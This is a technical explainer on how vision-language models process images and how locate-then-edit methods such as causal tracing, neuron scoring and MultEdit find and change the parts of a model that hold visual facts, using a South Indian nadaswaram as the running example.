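# How reliably can facts and visual concepts in vision-language models be changed by locating and editing the parts that hold them?

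## How a vision-language model answers a question about a picture, and how an edit is judged

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its answers depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and some of those answers are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a handful of them takes a lot of computation. Knowledge editing takes less. It makes a small change to a trained model that should correct one answer and leave the others alone. One family of editing methods, called locate-then-edit, searches the model for the layers or neurons that seem to hold a piece of knowledge and then changes only those.

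Researchers developed these methods on language models that handle only text, where a question usually names the thing it is about. A photograph usually contains no name. A model may have learned from text what a nadaswaram is (a South Indian wind instrument with a wooden body and a flaring bell) and still fail to name one in a picture. This example comes from *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026), whose CulturalBind benchmark contains about a thousand such concepts. Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model from Alibaba, described 68% of them acceptably from the name alone but scored only 35% when it had to recognise them in photographs. Whether an edit can fix this weakness depends on how the model gets from the photograph to the answer.

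### From the photograph to the answer

Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of a nadaswaram player and asks, "What is this instrument called?"

An image encoder cuts the photograph into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the patch and its surroundings. Many models use an existing encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of the research into how these models work internally, uses 576 patches. Google's Gemma 3 resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels. It then cuts the picture into 4,096 patches and averages their vectors down to 256 (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each of the 256 covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a nadaswaram that fills a twentieth of the frame gets about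 thirteen of them. Google's developers acknowledge in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that small objects can disappear at this fixed resolution, and they offer enlarged crops as a remedy. If the instrument disappears at this stage, no edit to a later part of the model can recover it.

The connector then converts the encoder's vectors into visual tokens, which are vectors of the width the language model uses. In Gemma 3, the connector is a single linear projection. Qwen3-VL uses a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Older models such as BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use a Q-Former, a small transformer that compresses the whole picture into a short sequence.

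The language model receives the visual tokens followed by the word tokens of the question, as one sequence. At each position in the sequence it keeps a vector, the hidden state, and each layer updates that vector by adding two things to it:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention module, and $m_i^{l}$ is the output of its MLP layer. Attention gathers information from other positions, and it is the only module that moves information between them. The MLP works on each position separately. Leaving out normalisation, it computes

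$$m_i^{l} = W_{out}\,\sigma\big(W_{in}(h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. One can read this as a store of keys and values. The matrix $W_{in}$ compares the incoming vector with many learned patterns, and $W_{out}$ adds up an output for the patterns that match. If the incoming vector represents the Space Needle, the output might push the model towards "Seattle". This reading is what makes the MLP such a tempting place to edit.

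Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens. Since the picture comes before the question, the model processes the visual tokens in the same way whatever the user asks. These tokens also can't be read as words in the early layers. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) uses the logit lens, which runs the model's output step on intermediate vectors to see which words they are closest to. For visual tokens from the part of a picture showing a plate, the logit lens gave nothing informative in the early layers, and gave "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on.

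At the top layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by a final matrix to get a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The most likely token becomes the first token of the answer. The model appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Two studies suggest how information about the instrument gets from the visual tokens to that last position. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen groups of positions in four LLaVA models, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In the lower layers, general information about the picture passed into the question's tokens. In the middle layers, information about the relevant object passed into the same tokens, and the higher layers carried the combined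 result to the last position. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, used a simpler task, object identification. They replaced the visual tokens on and immediately around an object, 33 on average, with an uninformative average token. LLaVA-1.5 then stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the cases where it had mentioned it when describing the picture. They also found that the last position takes information directly from the object's visual tokens in the middle to late layers. The two results can both be true, but they leave an editor with three candidate places to change "nadaswaram": the visual tokens, the question's tokens and the last position.

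Some newer models take in images differently. Qwen3-VL also adds visual features to the outputs of the first three language-model layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph and fed the altered version through either the input tokens or these later features, but not both. The 8B and 32B models changed 65–74% of their answers about the object's colour when only the input tokens carried the new colour, and none when only the later features did. The simple account therefore still holds for colour in photographs, although the original DeepStack model, which introduced the design, showed the opposite pattern. Gemma 4 12B has no separate image encoder and feeds patches of pixels straight to the language model (*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, 2026).

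### The residual stream and the order of the layers

Because every layer adds to the vector it receives, the final hidden state at the last position $N$ of a model with $L$ layers is a sum:

$$h_N^{L} = h_N^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(a_N^{l} + m_N^{l}\big)$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each module takes its input from the total so far and adds its output to that total. A change to layer 10 therefore alters the input of every later layer, but within one pass through the model it does not affect the first nine layers.

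This matters for pictures because many questions about them take two steps. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, separate identifying the subject of an image from connecting it to what the model has stored about it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, measured the second step alone. They kept only pictures whose subject the model had named correctly, asked it for a fact about that subject, and asked the text-only model it was built on an equivalent question in words. Eleven of 14 vision-language models did worse than their text-only counterparts. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for its text-only counterpart, while Gemma 3 12B and its counterpart both scored 40%.

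Venhoff and colleagues explain the lost accuracy by timing. The text-only models recall facts with early MLP layers, at the positions of the name. In the LLaVA models, the identity of a pictured thing becomes clear only in the middle to late layers, after the layers that would have supplied the facts. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it is clear early. Copying the early MLP outputs of the text-only model into the LLaVA models recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% for copying to random positions. This is decent causal evidence that timing explains part of the gap, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

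Prompting the models to reason step by step also helped some of them. Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve. The gains probably came because a name the model has written out becomes part of its input and goes through the early layers like any other word. An edit in the later layers could therefore teach a model to name the nadaswaram but leave it unable to connect the photograph with anything else it has stored about the instrument.

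### Facts, entities and concepts

Work on editing usually represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The Space Needle is an entity, meaning one particular thing, while "nadaswaram" names a visual concept, meaning a category with many instances.

An entity edit has to hold for the same thing under different conditions. If an edit concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, the test photographs all show that bridge, from different angles and in different weather. An edit to a concept such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument, has to hold for instruments that the editor has never processed, of different makes, held by other people and in other settings. Nikandrou and colleagues confirmed this difference by using an image encoder to compare each edit photograph with the photograph that tests whether the edit carries over. The average similarity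 was 0.756 for their concepts and 0.853 for VLKEB, a benchmark of entities, on a scale where 1 means that the encoder's vectors for the two images point in the same direction. A concept edit also needs a boundary, so an edit about the nadaswaram should apply to every nadaswaram but not to the similar-looking oboe.

That boundary is hard to draw in the many benchmarks that use counterfactual edits, which overwrite a true answer with a false one so that there is something to change in every model. If an edit relabels the nadaswaram as "oboe", for example, it is unclear what the model should answer about a real oboe. Nikandrou and colleagues avoid this problem by editing only concepts that a model fails to recognise and always supplying the true name.

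### Locate-then-edit and the alternatives

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the locate-then-edit idea with a method called ROME. ROME uses causal tracing, which corrupts an input and then restores one internal activation at a time to find those that bring back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, this pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. ROME then changed one matrix in one of these layers so that the key for "Space Needle" returned a value leading to "Paris". Its successor, MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), spreads the change over several layers. It edits them from lowest to highest and recomputes the activations after each edit, because each edit alters the input to the layers above. MEMIT inserted 10,000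 facts at once into GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and the edited model gave the new answer for 97% of them.

Other editors change the model without first searching for the part that holds the fact. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the corrected example, usually in one chosen part of the model, and tends to overfit to that example. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, which trains small auxiliary networks to convert the fine-tuning gradient into a better-targeted weight change. The networks' training penalises edits for failing on related inputs and for any change to the model's outputs on unrelated ones.

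External memories keep the original weights and store the edits beside them. SERAC uses a classifier to decide whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit and, if it does, sends the question to a separate model. GRACE stores an internal activation with a replacement output, and applies the replacement only when a new activation is close enough to the stored one. WISE edits a copy of an MLP matrix and routes each input through either the copy or the original. IKE, an in-context editor, puts demonstrations of the new knowledge into the prompt and changes no weights.

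These differences matter when reading results, because an editor may change a particular layer even if nobody has located anything there. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that many editors for vision-language models update fixed layers. In the tests by Nikandrou and colleagues, MEND and fine-tuning of the language model both changed that model's last layer, while GRACE and WISE used whichever middle or late layer scored best on a development set, so the test results for these four methods are not evidence for or against localization.

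### Seven measures of an edit

Let $f$ be the model before the edit and $f'$ the model after it. The edit consists of a photograph $v$, a question $q$ and the new answer $a$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all edits and test items. *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas of this form for edit success, generality and locality. Portability can be written the same way.

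| Measure | Formula | A test after the nadaswaram edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(v,q)=a\}$ | The edit photograph: "What is this instrument called?" |
| Text generality | $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(v,\tilde q)=a\}$, with $\tilde q$ a rewording of $q$ | The edit photograph: "Can you name the instrument shown here?" |
| Image generality | $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(\tilde v,q)=a\}$, with $\tilde v$ another image of the same concept | A different nadaswaram: "What is this instrument called?" |
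| Text locality | $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(\varnothing,p)=f(\varnothing,p)\}$, with $p$ an unrelated question and $\varnothing$ no image | No image: "Who wrote *Don Quixote*?" |
| Image locality | $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(u,p)=f(u,p)\}$, with $u$ an unrelated image | A trumpet player: "What is the man holding?" |
| Text portability | $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(\varnothing,r)=b\}$, with $r$ a related question and $b$ its true answer | No image: "What shape is the end of a nadaswaram?" |
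| Image portability | $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(v,r)=b\}$ | The edit photograph: "In which region is this wind instrument commonly played at weddings?" |

Locality tests compare the edited model's answers with the original model's, so an unchanged wrong answer counts as a pass. The difficulty of the test depends on which inputs the testers choose as unrelated. For example, a photograph of a trumpet player is a harder test than one of a bus.

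Most papers call edit success "reliability". Mitchell and colleagues use "edit success" for an average over the edit example and its rewordings, and they measure locality by how far the model's output probabilities shift. Scores with the same name are therefore not always comparable.

Edit success is the easiest of the seven to score well on, because it tests the same example that the editor fitted. An editor that made the model answer "nadaswaram" only for this exact photograph and question would score 100% on edit success and both kinds of locality, but zero on both kinds of generality. An editor that made the model answer "nadaswaram" to everything would score perfectly on edit success and generality, but very low on locality.

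Editors with nearly equal edit success can fail in opposite ways. Nikandrou and colleagues corrected 871 recognition errors in Qwen3-VL 4B, one at a time. GRACE reached 99.5% edit success and 97.4% image locality, but only 2.4% text generality and 4.6% image generality. It applies its stored replacement only to activations very close to the original, and even a reworded question usually produces activations outside that range. IKE reached 99.7% edit success and 99.8% image generality, but only 23.4% text locality and 31.7% image locality.

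Portability is even further removed from the edit because it depends on knowledge the edit didn't supply. A model that has just learned to label a photograph "nadaswaram" can answer the question about weddings only if it already has the relevant fact and can retrieve it from the picture. It may also have answered correctly before the edit, so a portability score means little without the unedited model's score for comparison.

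## Finding where a visual fact or concept is held

To edit what a vision-language model answers about the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, researchers first have to choose which layers, neurons or visual tokens to change. Several procedures do this by scoring every candidate part of the model, but they measure different things and often select different parts of the same model.

### Causal tracing in text-only models

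Causal tracing starts with a question the model answers correctly, such as "What city is the Space Needle in?", and runs the model under three conditions.

1. In the clean run, the model gets the question unchanged. The researcher records all the activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
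3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher resets one activation, at token position $i$ and layer $l$, to its clean value. The model computes everything after that as usual.

The tracing effect is the amount of probability that comes back:

$$E(i,l) = P_{\text{restored}(i,l)}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Suppose the probability is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the restored run. The effect is then 0.35. Some studies divide this by the whole drop to get a recovery rate:

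$$R(i,l) = \frac{P_{\text{restored}(i,l)} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In this example the recovery rate is 0.5, so resetting a single activation undid half of the damage.

The meaning of a large effect depends on which activation the researcher restores. If the researcher restores the hidden state, a large effect shows that information about the Space Needle is present at that point, but an earlier layer may have put it there. If the researcher restores the output of an MLP layer, a large effect shows that this layer's own contribution partly recovers the answer, which is closer to what someone editing the model needs to know. Restoring one MLP layer often has too little effect to measure, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together.

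The details of the procedure can change which locations it identifies. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that corrupting different tokens can lead to different locations. They worry that noise puts the model into a state unlike anything in its training. They also suspect that restoring a wide window of layers together exaggerates the peaks, because the layers can have a combined effect that none of them has alone. They advise against using probability as the measure, since it can miss parts of the model that make the right answer less likely.

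Tracing is also slow, because a full map needs a separate run for every combination of layer and position. Gu and colleagues report figures of 392 and 571 seconds for tracing a single edit in BLIP2-OPT, a fairly small vision-language model. The same model took about a tenth of a second to produce an ordinary answer.

### Corrupting a picture, or the words that refer to it

A little noise is enough to hide a name in a text question because the name usually takes up fewer than five tokens, whereas a photograph takes up hundreds. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) added noise to all 576 visual tokens in LLaVA and to the words that referred to the picture. After that much noise, restoring a few layers did little to recover the answer, and they could not get a usable trace.

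Basu and colleagues therefore kept the photograph fixed and changed the question. In the clean run, the model gets a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?" In the corrupted run, "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building", so the question can be answered without the photograph, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. They then copied the outputs of MLP and attention modules from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured the effect by the same subtraction as in text models.

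In LLaVA-7B, whose language model has 32 layers, the MLP effect was concentrated in layers 1–4. It was in layers 4–7 in a text-only model with the same language backbone, which was given the same questions with the names written out. Questions that combined the picture with a written condition, such as a film by "this director" from 2006, involved a broader range of early and middle layers.

Basu and colleagues conclude that LLaVA retrieves facts about pictures from earlier layers than a text-only model uses for facts about names. The comparison is not clear-cut, because LLaVA gave a trace when they restored one layer at a time, while the text-only model gave no significant trace until they restored a window of five layers. The layer ranges they found for the two models start only three layers apart, which is less than the width of that window.

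When causal tracing corrupts the input by swapping a word in the question, it gives the visual tokens a score of zero, however much the model relies on them. The picture comes before the question, so the visual tokens have exactly the same activations in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring them changes nothing.

The method can detect where the model processes the difference between "this building" and "Taj Mahal". The model might retrieve facts about the pictured building there, as Basu and colleagues believe, or it might identify which building the question is about. In the corrupted run, the early layers probably start retrieving facts about the Taj Mahal. Restoring their clean outputs would remove some of those facts and let the model use the picture instead, even if the link between the Space Needle and Seattle is stored elsewhere. This second explanation fits better with the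 finding by Venhoff and colleagues that the identity of a pictured thing becomes clear only in the middle to late layers of LLaVA models.

Noise can work if it is added to the image itself. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, an older Alibaba model, whether a certain object was in each of 500 everyday photographs. They added noise to the whole image, then restored clean activations for one of seven groups of tokens at a time, such as the visual tokens on the object, the words naming it or the last token. Two differences could explain why they got traces and Basu and colleagues did not. Their noise passed through the image encoder, so the language model still received the kind of vectors the encoder produces, and they restored whole groups of tokens together. Grouping also reduces the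 computation, since seven groups, 32 layers and three kinds of activation require 672 restored runs per image, compared with tens of thousands if each token is restored separately.

When Li and colleagues restored hidden states, the visual tokens mattered most in layers 0–10 and the last token mattered most in layers 18–31. The MLP layers showed a similar progression, from the visual tokens on the object, to the words naming it in the middle layers, to the last token.

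Asking "Is there a nadaswaram in the image?" has a drawback for anyone interested in editing, because the question already contains the name. The model only has to match the word to the picture, not produce the word itself. The object was also always present, so the right answer was always "yes", and an activation that made the model more inclined to say "yes" to anything would count as helping it to recognise the object.

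A more precise method is to change only what the question is about. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) used image-editing software to replace an object, change its colour or material, or alter its relation to another object, while leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. For the nadaswaram, this could mean putting an oboe in the player's hands. They kept only the cases where the model answered correctly on the original picture and wrongly on the altered one, and they discarded about a tenth of the altered pictures because the edit had failed or had also altered other regions. The two runs therefore differ mainly in one object or property. The method takes a lot of preparation, and it introduces a selection effect because it excludes pictures where the edit did not change the model's answer.

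Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which has a Q-Former, on yes/no questions. They found that both models relied on the visual tokens in layers 0–5 and combined picture and text in layers 6–15. After that, the question's tokens mattered most. The models assembled information about objects earlier than information about attributes and relations.

An older result shows how much the architecture can affect a trace. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) corrupted all 577 patch vectors in BLIP and asked it about colours. In the part of the model that reads the question, restoring a state helped appreciably only in the last of 12 layers. But BLIP feeds the image into its language layers repeatedly through cross-attention, instead of placing visual tokens beside the words. Even if a state is restored in layer 3, later layers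 take in the corrupted image again. Palit and colleagues suggest that the final layers may override earlier ones, so the result is weak evidence that the earlier layers do nothing.

### Scoring neurons and layers by their push towards a word

Other procedures avoid these repeated runs by passing each module's output separately through the model's final matrix to show which words it favours. This works because the final hidden state is the sum of those outputs.

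The finest-grained version scores single neurons. A neuron here is one entry in the middle of an MLP layer, together with the vector that it adds to the output when active. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, count 352,256 of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, use a contribution score from earlier work by Haowen Pan and colleagues. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and answer token $t$, it is

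$$s_{i,t}^{l} = o_i^{l}\,(u_t \cdot w_i^{l})$$

where $o_i^{l}$ is the neuron's activation at the last position, $w_i^{l}$ is the vector it adds to the output, and $u_t$ is the row of the final matrix for token $t$. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active and its vector points towards the answer. One pass through the model is enough to rank every neuron. Fu and colleagues' editor, DECODE, then edits the neurons at the top of the ranking.

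With this score, the depth varied between models. When the question referred to a picture, the top neurons in InstructBLIP sat in shallower layers than when the question was text alone. In LLaVA and Qwen-VL they were mostly deep in both cases. (Fu and colleagues also found that pictures and names activate largely separate neurons, which matters for testing an edit in text.)

Scoring neurons one by one makes most sense if each has a fairly consistent role. Wang and colleagues warn that a single neuron may mix several concepts, which limits what neuron-level explanations can show. Xu and colleagues found neurons in LLaVA with a recognisable subject, such as one that responded to both pictures of doughnuts and text about them. But they looked at only the 50 inputs that activated each neuron most strongly, so they could have missed weaker responses to other things. Even if every neuron had a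 single role, a model might still recognise a nadaswaram through separate neurons for wood, flared shapes and wind instruments, without having one for the nadaswaram itself.

VisEdit, the editor that Chen and colleagues built, chooses its edit site in two steps. The first scores whole modules. For the output $r$ of an attention module or MLP layer at the last position, the score is

$$C(r) = \sqrt{p(r)\,v(r)}$$

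Here $p(r)$ is the probability of the answer's key token when $r$ alone goes through the final matrix. The other factor, $v(r)$, is that token's score before conversion to a probability, divided by the largest such score from any module. Chen and colleagues include $v(r)$ because an output can strongly favour a word but be too small to affect the sum. In LLaVA-1.5, deeper layers scored higher than shallow ones.

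The second step looks for the important regions of the picture. Chen and colleagues add noise to one visual token at a time, just before a chosen layer, and recompute that layer's attention output at the last position. If $a$ is the original output and $\tilde a$ the new one, the visual token's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\cos(a,\tilde a)\big)$$

The score is 0 if the attention output keeps its direction and 1 if it reverses. When the scores were plotted over the photograph as heatmaps, those from the high-scoring deep layers concentrated on the objects that the question mentioned. For the nadaswaram, tokens on the instrument should score high, and most of those on the player and the background should score low. The procedure needs one small recomputation per visual token, so it takes much less computation than full tracing. But a large change in the attention output may have nothing to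 do with the answer, so a bright background might also score high.

LDKE, the editor from Gu and colleagues, has the cheapest procedure. It takes the hidden state at the last position just before and just after each MLP layer, runs both through the output step, and compares the log-probability of the new answer $a$:

$$c_l = \log P_{\text{after}}^{l}(a) - \log P_{\text{before}}^{l}(a)$$

Gu and colleagues edit the layers with the highest scores. Finding these layers takes 4.66 milliseconds, so they can choose different ones for every edit.

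Here $a$ is the answer the editor wants, which the model does not yet give. If the model calls the nadaswaram an oboe, LDKE's score finds the layers that already push towards "nadaswaram", not the layers responsible for "oboe". This could be useful for a correction, since the model may have some weak evidence for the right name that an edit can strengthen. It makes less sense for a counterfactual edit, because the new answer is false and a layer that happens to push towards it is not holding a fact about the picture.

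LDKE also considers only the second half of the layers, which Gu and colleagues chose based on the tracing results of Li and colleagues. This choice is therefore not independent evidence that later layers hold visual knowledge.

### Why the results disagree

The table sets the main findings side by side. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers.

| Study | Measurement | Question | Where the scores were high |
|---|---|---|---|
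| Basu and colleagues | Restoring activations after a change to the words | A fact about the pictured thing | MLP layers 1–4 in LLaVA, at the words that refer to the picture |
| Li and colleagues | Restoring activations after noise on the picture | Is this object present? | Hidden states in layers 0–10 at the visual tokens and 18–31 at the last token, in LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat |
| Wang and colleagues | Restoring activations after a change to one object, attribute or relation | Yes/no questions about it | MLP at the last token: layer 18 in LLaVA, layer 23 in InstructBLIP |
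| Chen and colleagues | Direct push towards the answer | Open questions | Deep layers of LLaVA, at the last token |
| Fu and colleagues | Direct push towards the answer, by neuron | A fact about the pictured thing | Shallower layers in InstructBLIP, deep layers in LLaVA and Qwen-VL, at the last token |

Much of the conflict between findings of "early" and "late" layers comes from which token position is measured. Li and colleagues found both early and late layers in the same model, with the same questions, by restoring different tokens. An answer has to reach the last token before the model can give it, so measuring only there tends to identify late layers.

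Position doesn't explain all of the disagreement. At the words in the question that refer to the object, Basu and colleagues found the MLP effect in layers 1–4, Li and colleagues found it in the middle layers, and Wang and colleagues found it in layers 6–12, although all three studied LLaVA. The most likely explanation is that they corrupted the input differently, which partly determines which layers can show an effect. Changing the words makes the clean and corrupted runs differ at those words from the start, so restoring even the first layers can have an effect. If only the picture is changed, the words start out identical in both runs, and restoring them can't help until attention has carried some information from the picture into them. Running both kinds of corruption on the same questions would show how much of the disagreement this explains.

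The direct scores have their own bias towards late layers, because they measure only what a module adds directly to the final answer. If an early MLP layer supplies information that a later layer turns into "nadaswaram", the score goes to the later layer. An early layer may also score low only because the final matrix cannot decode its output, as may have happened with the visual tokens, where the logit lens showed nothing informative in the early layers.

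The type of question also matters. Wang and colleagues decoded the module outputs in LLaVA and found that the important attention layers favoured clues such as "woman" and "ski", while the MLP layers favoured "yes" or "no". So some of the late MLP effect in yes/no studies probably comes from the model producing the answer "yes", which has little to do with where it stores a visual concept.

The remaining possible explanation is architecture. Fu and colleagues applied one score to three models and got different depths, so the models probably do differ, but the direction of the difference is less certain. They place the important neurons for pictures at shallower layers in InstructBLIP than in LLaVA. Wang and colleagues, who also measured the last token, found that the most influential MLP layer came later in InstructBLIP than in LLaVA. Fu and colleagues used a direct score on factual questions,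 while Wang and colleagues used tracing on yes/no questions. Either the method or the type of question could explain the conflicting results.

The layers where a concept appears to be held can depend heavily on the method used to find them, even within one model. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, compared three ways of scoring neurons in MiniGPT-4. Their method paints an object out of a photograph, finds the neurons whose activations at the visual tokens change most, and then filters these by how much they affect the object's name in the caption. It selected neurons mostly in the middle to later layers, while an older gradient-based method by Schwettmann and colleagues selected neurons mostly in early layers, and Pan and colleagues' score selected neurons mostly in the final layer.

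Sato and Takagi then checked the selections by adding noise to the chosen neurons while the model wrote captions. They tested 30 kinds of object and used the same number of neurons for each method. Noise in the neurons chosen by their own method removed the object from the caption 77% of the time, and the model still named other objects correctly 70% of the time. Noise in the gradient-based neurons removed the target almost as often, at 75%, but the model named other objects correctly only 37% of the time. With Pan's neurons, the model named other objects correctly 74% of the time, but the noise removed the target only 37% of the time. The comparison is a bit unfair to Pan's score, which was designed for the last token of the text but which Sato and Takagi averaged over the visual tokens.

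Several studies agree that in LLaVA, information seems to reach the last token through attention in the middle of the network. Basu and colleagues found that transfer from the words referring to the picture was strongest in layers 16–17. Li and colleagues saw attention to the object's tokens rise sharply around layer 15, and Wang and colleagues found the largest attention effect at layer 16. The studies used different questions and measurements, which makes this finding more credible than any of the claims about MLP layers. However, it concerns how information travels, and changing a stored fact requires knowing where that information comes from.

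### Rewording the question and changing the photograph

If a fact had a fixed location, rewording the question should not move it. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, tried this in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They gave it the beginnings of sentences that it completed with "Paris" and traced the answer each time:

| Beginning of the sentence | Layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
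| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

Tracing pointed to layer 18 for one sentence about the Space Needle and layer 14 for another. For Elon Musk's birthplace, it pointed to layer 7, although the editing software changes layer 17 by default.

Benz and colleagues present these few examples as hand-picked. They say that the traces for a fact usually fell in a similar region, but that tracing did not reliably identify one layer. Some of the variation may also come from other words in the sentence. In two of the Space Needle sentences, "Seattle" was already among the model's top ten candidates by layer 3, probably because of the word "downtown". The variation still matters because ROME changes a single layer, and the range from layer 12 to layer 20 covers a sixth of the network. Someone who traced only one wording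 would not know that tracing another gives a result eight layers away.

The equivalent test for a visual concept keeps the question the same and changes the photograph. A researcher could trace "What is this instrument called?" over twenty pictures of different nadaswarams and check whether the trace identifies the same layers or neurons each time.

Sato and Takagi come close to this test. They used three photographs of each kind of object and selected a separate group of neurons from each photograph, but they do not report how many neurons the three groups share. Their noise test offers some indirect evidence, because they added noise to the neurons selected from one photograph and then captioned all three. The 77% average suggests that neurons found in one picture of a bed or a banana often matter in other pictures of the same thing. But that average includes the photograph used for the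 selection, and results varied a lot between objects. At the lowest noise level, the target disappeared from 74% of the captions for beds and only 11% of those for bears. They also set the selection thresholds by hand for each object. So there is some reason to think that the location of a common object carries over from one photograph to another. The evidence is much thinner for a rare object like the nadaswaram, which the model often fails to recognise. Sato and Takagi's method only works if the model already names the object in its caption.

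## Writing the change into the model

Once a researcher has chosen where to edit, making the change can be quick. MultEdit, the editor that Basu and colleagues built from their tracing results, changes a single matrix in an early layer of LLaVA. A short formula gives the new matrix and shows how strongly the edit will affect other photographs.

### From one photograph to a key and a value

Suppose a user gives LLaVA a photograph of a nadaswaram and asks, "What is this instrument called?", and the model outputs "oboe". MultEdit corrects this error by editing $W_{out}$ in one MLP layer. The vector entering this matrix is the key, and the vector leaving it is the value.

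One ordinary pass through the model produces the key $k$ at the last token of the phrase that refers to the picture, here "instrument". Each entry in the key is the activation of one neuron, so a key in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 11,008 entries.

Finding the new value $z$ takes more work. Basu and colleagues keep every weight fixed, replace the matrix's output at that token with a vector they can adjust, and use gradient descent to minimise

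$$-\log P(\text{nadaswaram}\mid\text{photograph, question})$$

The resulting vector makes the later layers produce the word "nadaswaram". It does not have to encode anything else about the instrument, because the loss depends only on the word.

MultEdit then needs a matrix that returns $z$ when it receives $k$. If $W_0$ is the matrix before the edit and $W$ is the matrix after it, MultEdit chooses $W$ to minimise

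$$\|Wk - z\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W_0\|^2$$

The first term is small when the new matrix returns the right value. The second penalises any change to the weights, to protect the model's other answers. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Basu and colleagues chose 0.01 after trying several values.

### Deriving the new matrix

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

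$$(Wk - z)k^\top + \lambda(W - W_0) = 0$$

Let $D = W - W_0$ be the change to the matrix, and let $d = z - W_0k$ be the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the old matrix returns. Then $Wk - z = Dk - d$, and the equation becomes

$$D\,(kk^\top + \lambda I) = d\,k^\top$$

Multiplying $k^\top$ by the matrix in brackets only rescales it, because $k^\top(kk^\top + \lambda I) = (k^\top k + \lambda)\,k^\top$. So $D = d\,k^\top/(\lambda + k^\top k)$ solves the equation. It is the only solution when $\lambda$ is positive, since the matrix in brackets then has an inverse. Written out in full, the edited matrix is

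$$W = W_0 + \frac{(z - W_0k)\,k^\top}{\lambda + k^\top k}$$

Basu and colleagues write the same solution with a matrix inverse, but the version here makes it easier to see how much the edit changes. For a key of length 1 and $\lambda = 0.01$, the new matrix closes 99% of the gap between the old value and the new one. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the edit closes the whole gap with the smallest possible change to the weights.

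### Which other photographs the edit affects

Now suppose a different photograph or question produces the key $k'$. The edited matrix returns

$$Wk' = W_0k' + \frac{k^\top k'}{\lambda + k^\top k}\,d$$

The edit pushes every input along the line given by $d$, and only the size and sign of the push vary. The fraction in front of $d$ is the share of the change that the new input receives, and it depends on the dot product $k^\top k'$, which measures how much the two keys point in the same direction.

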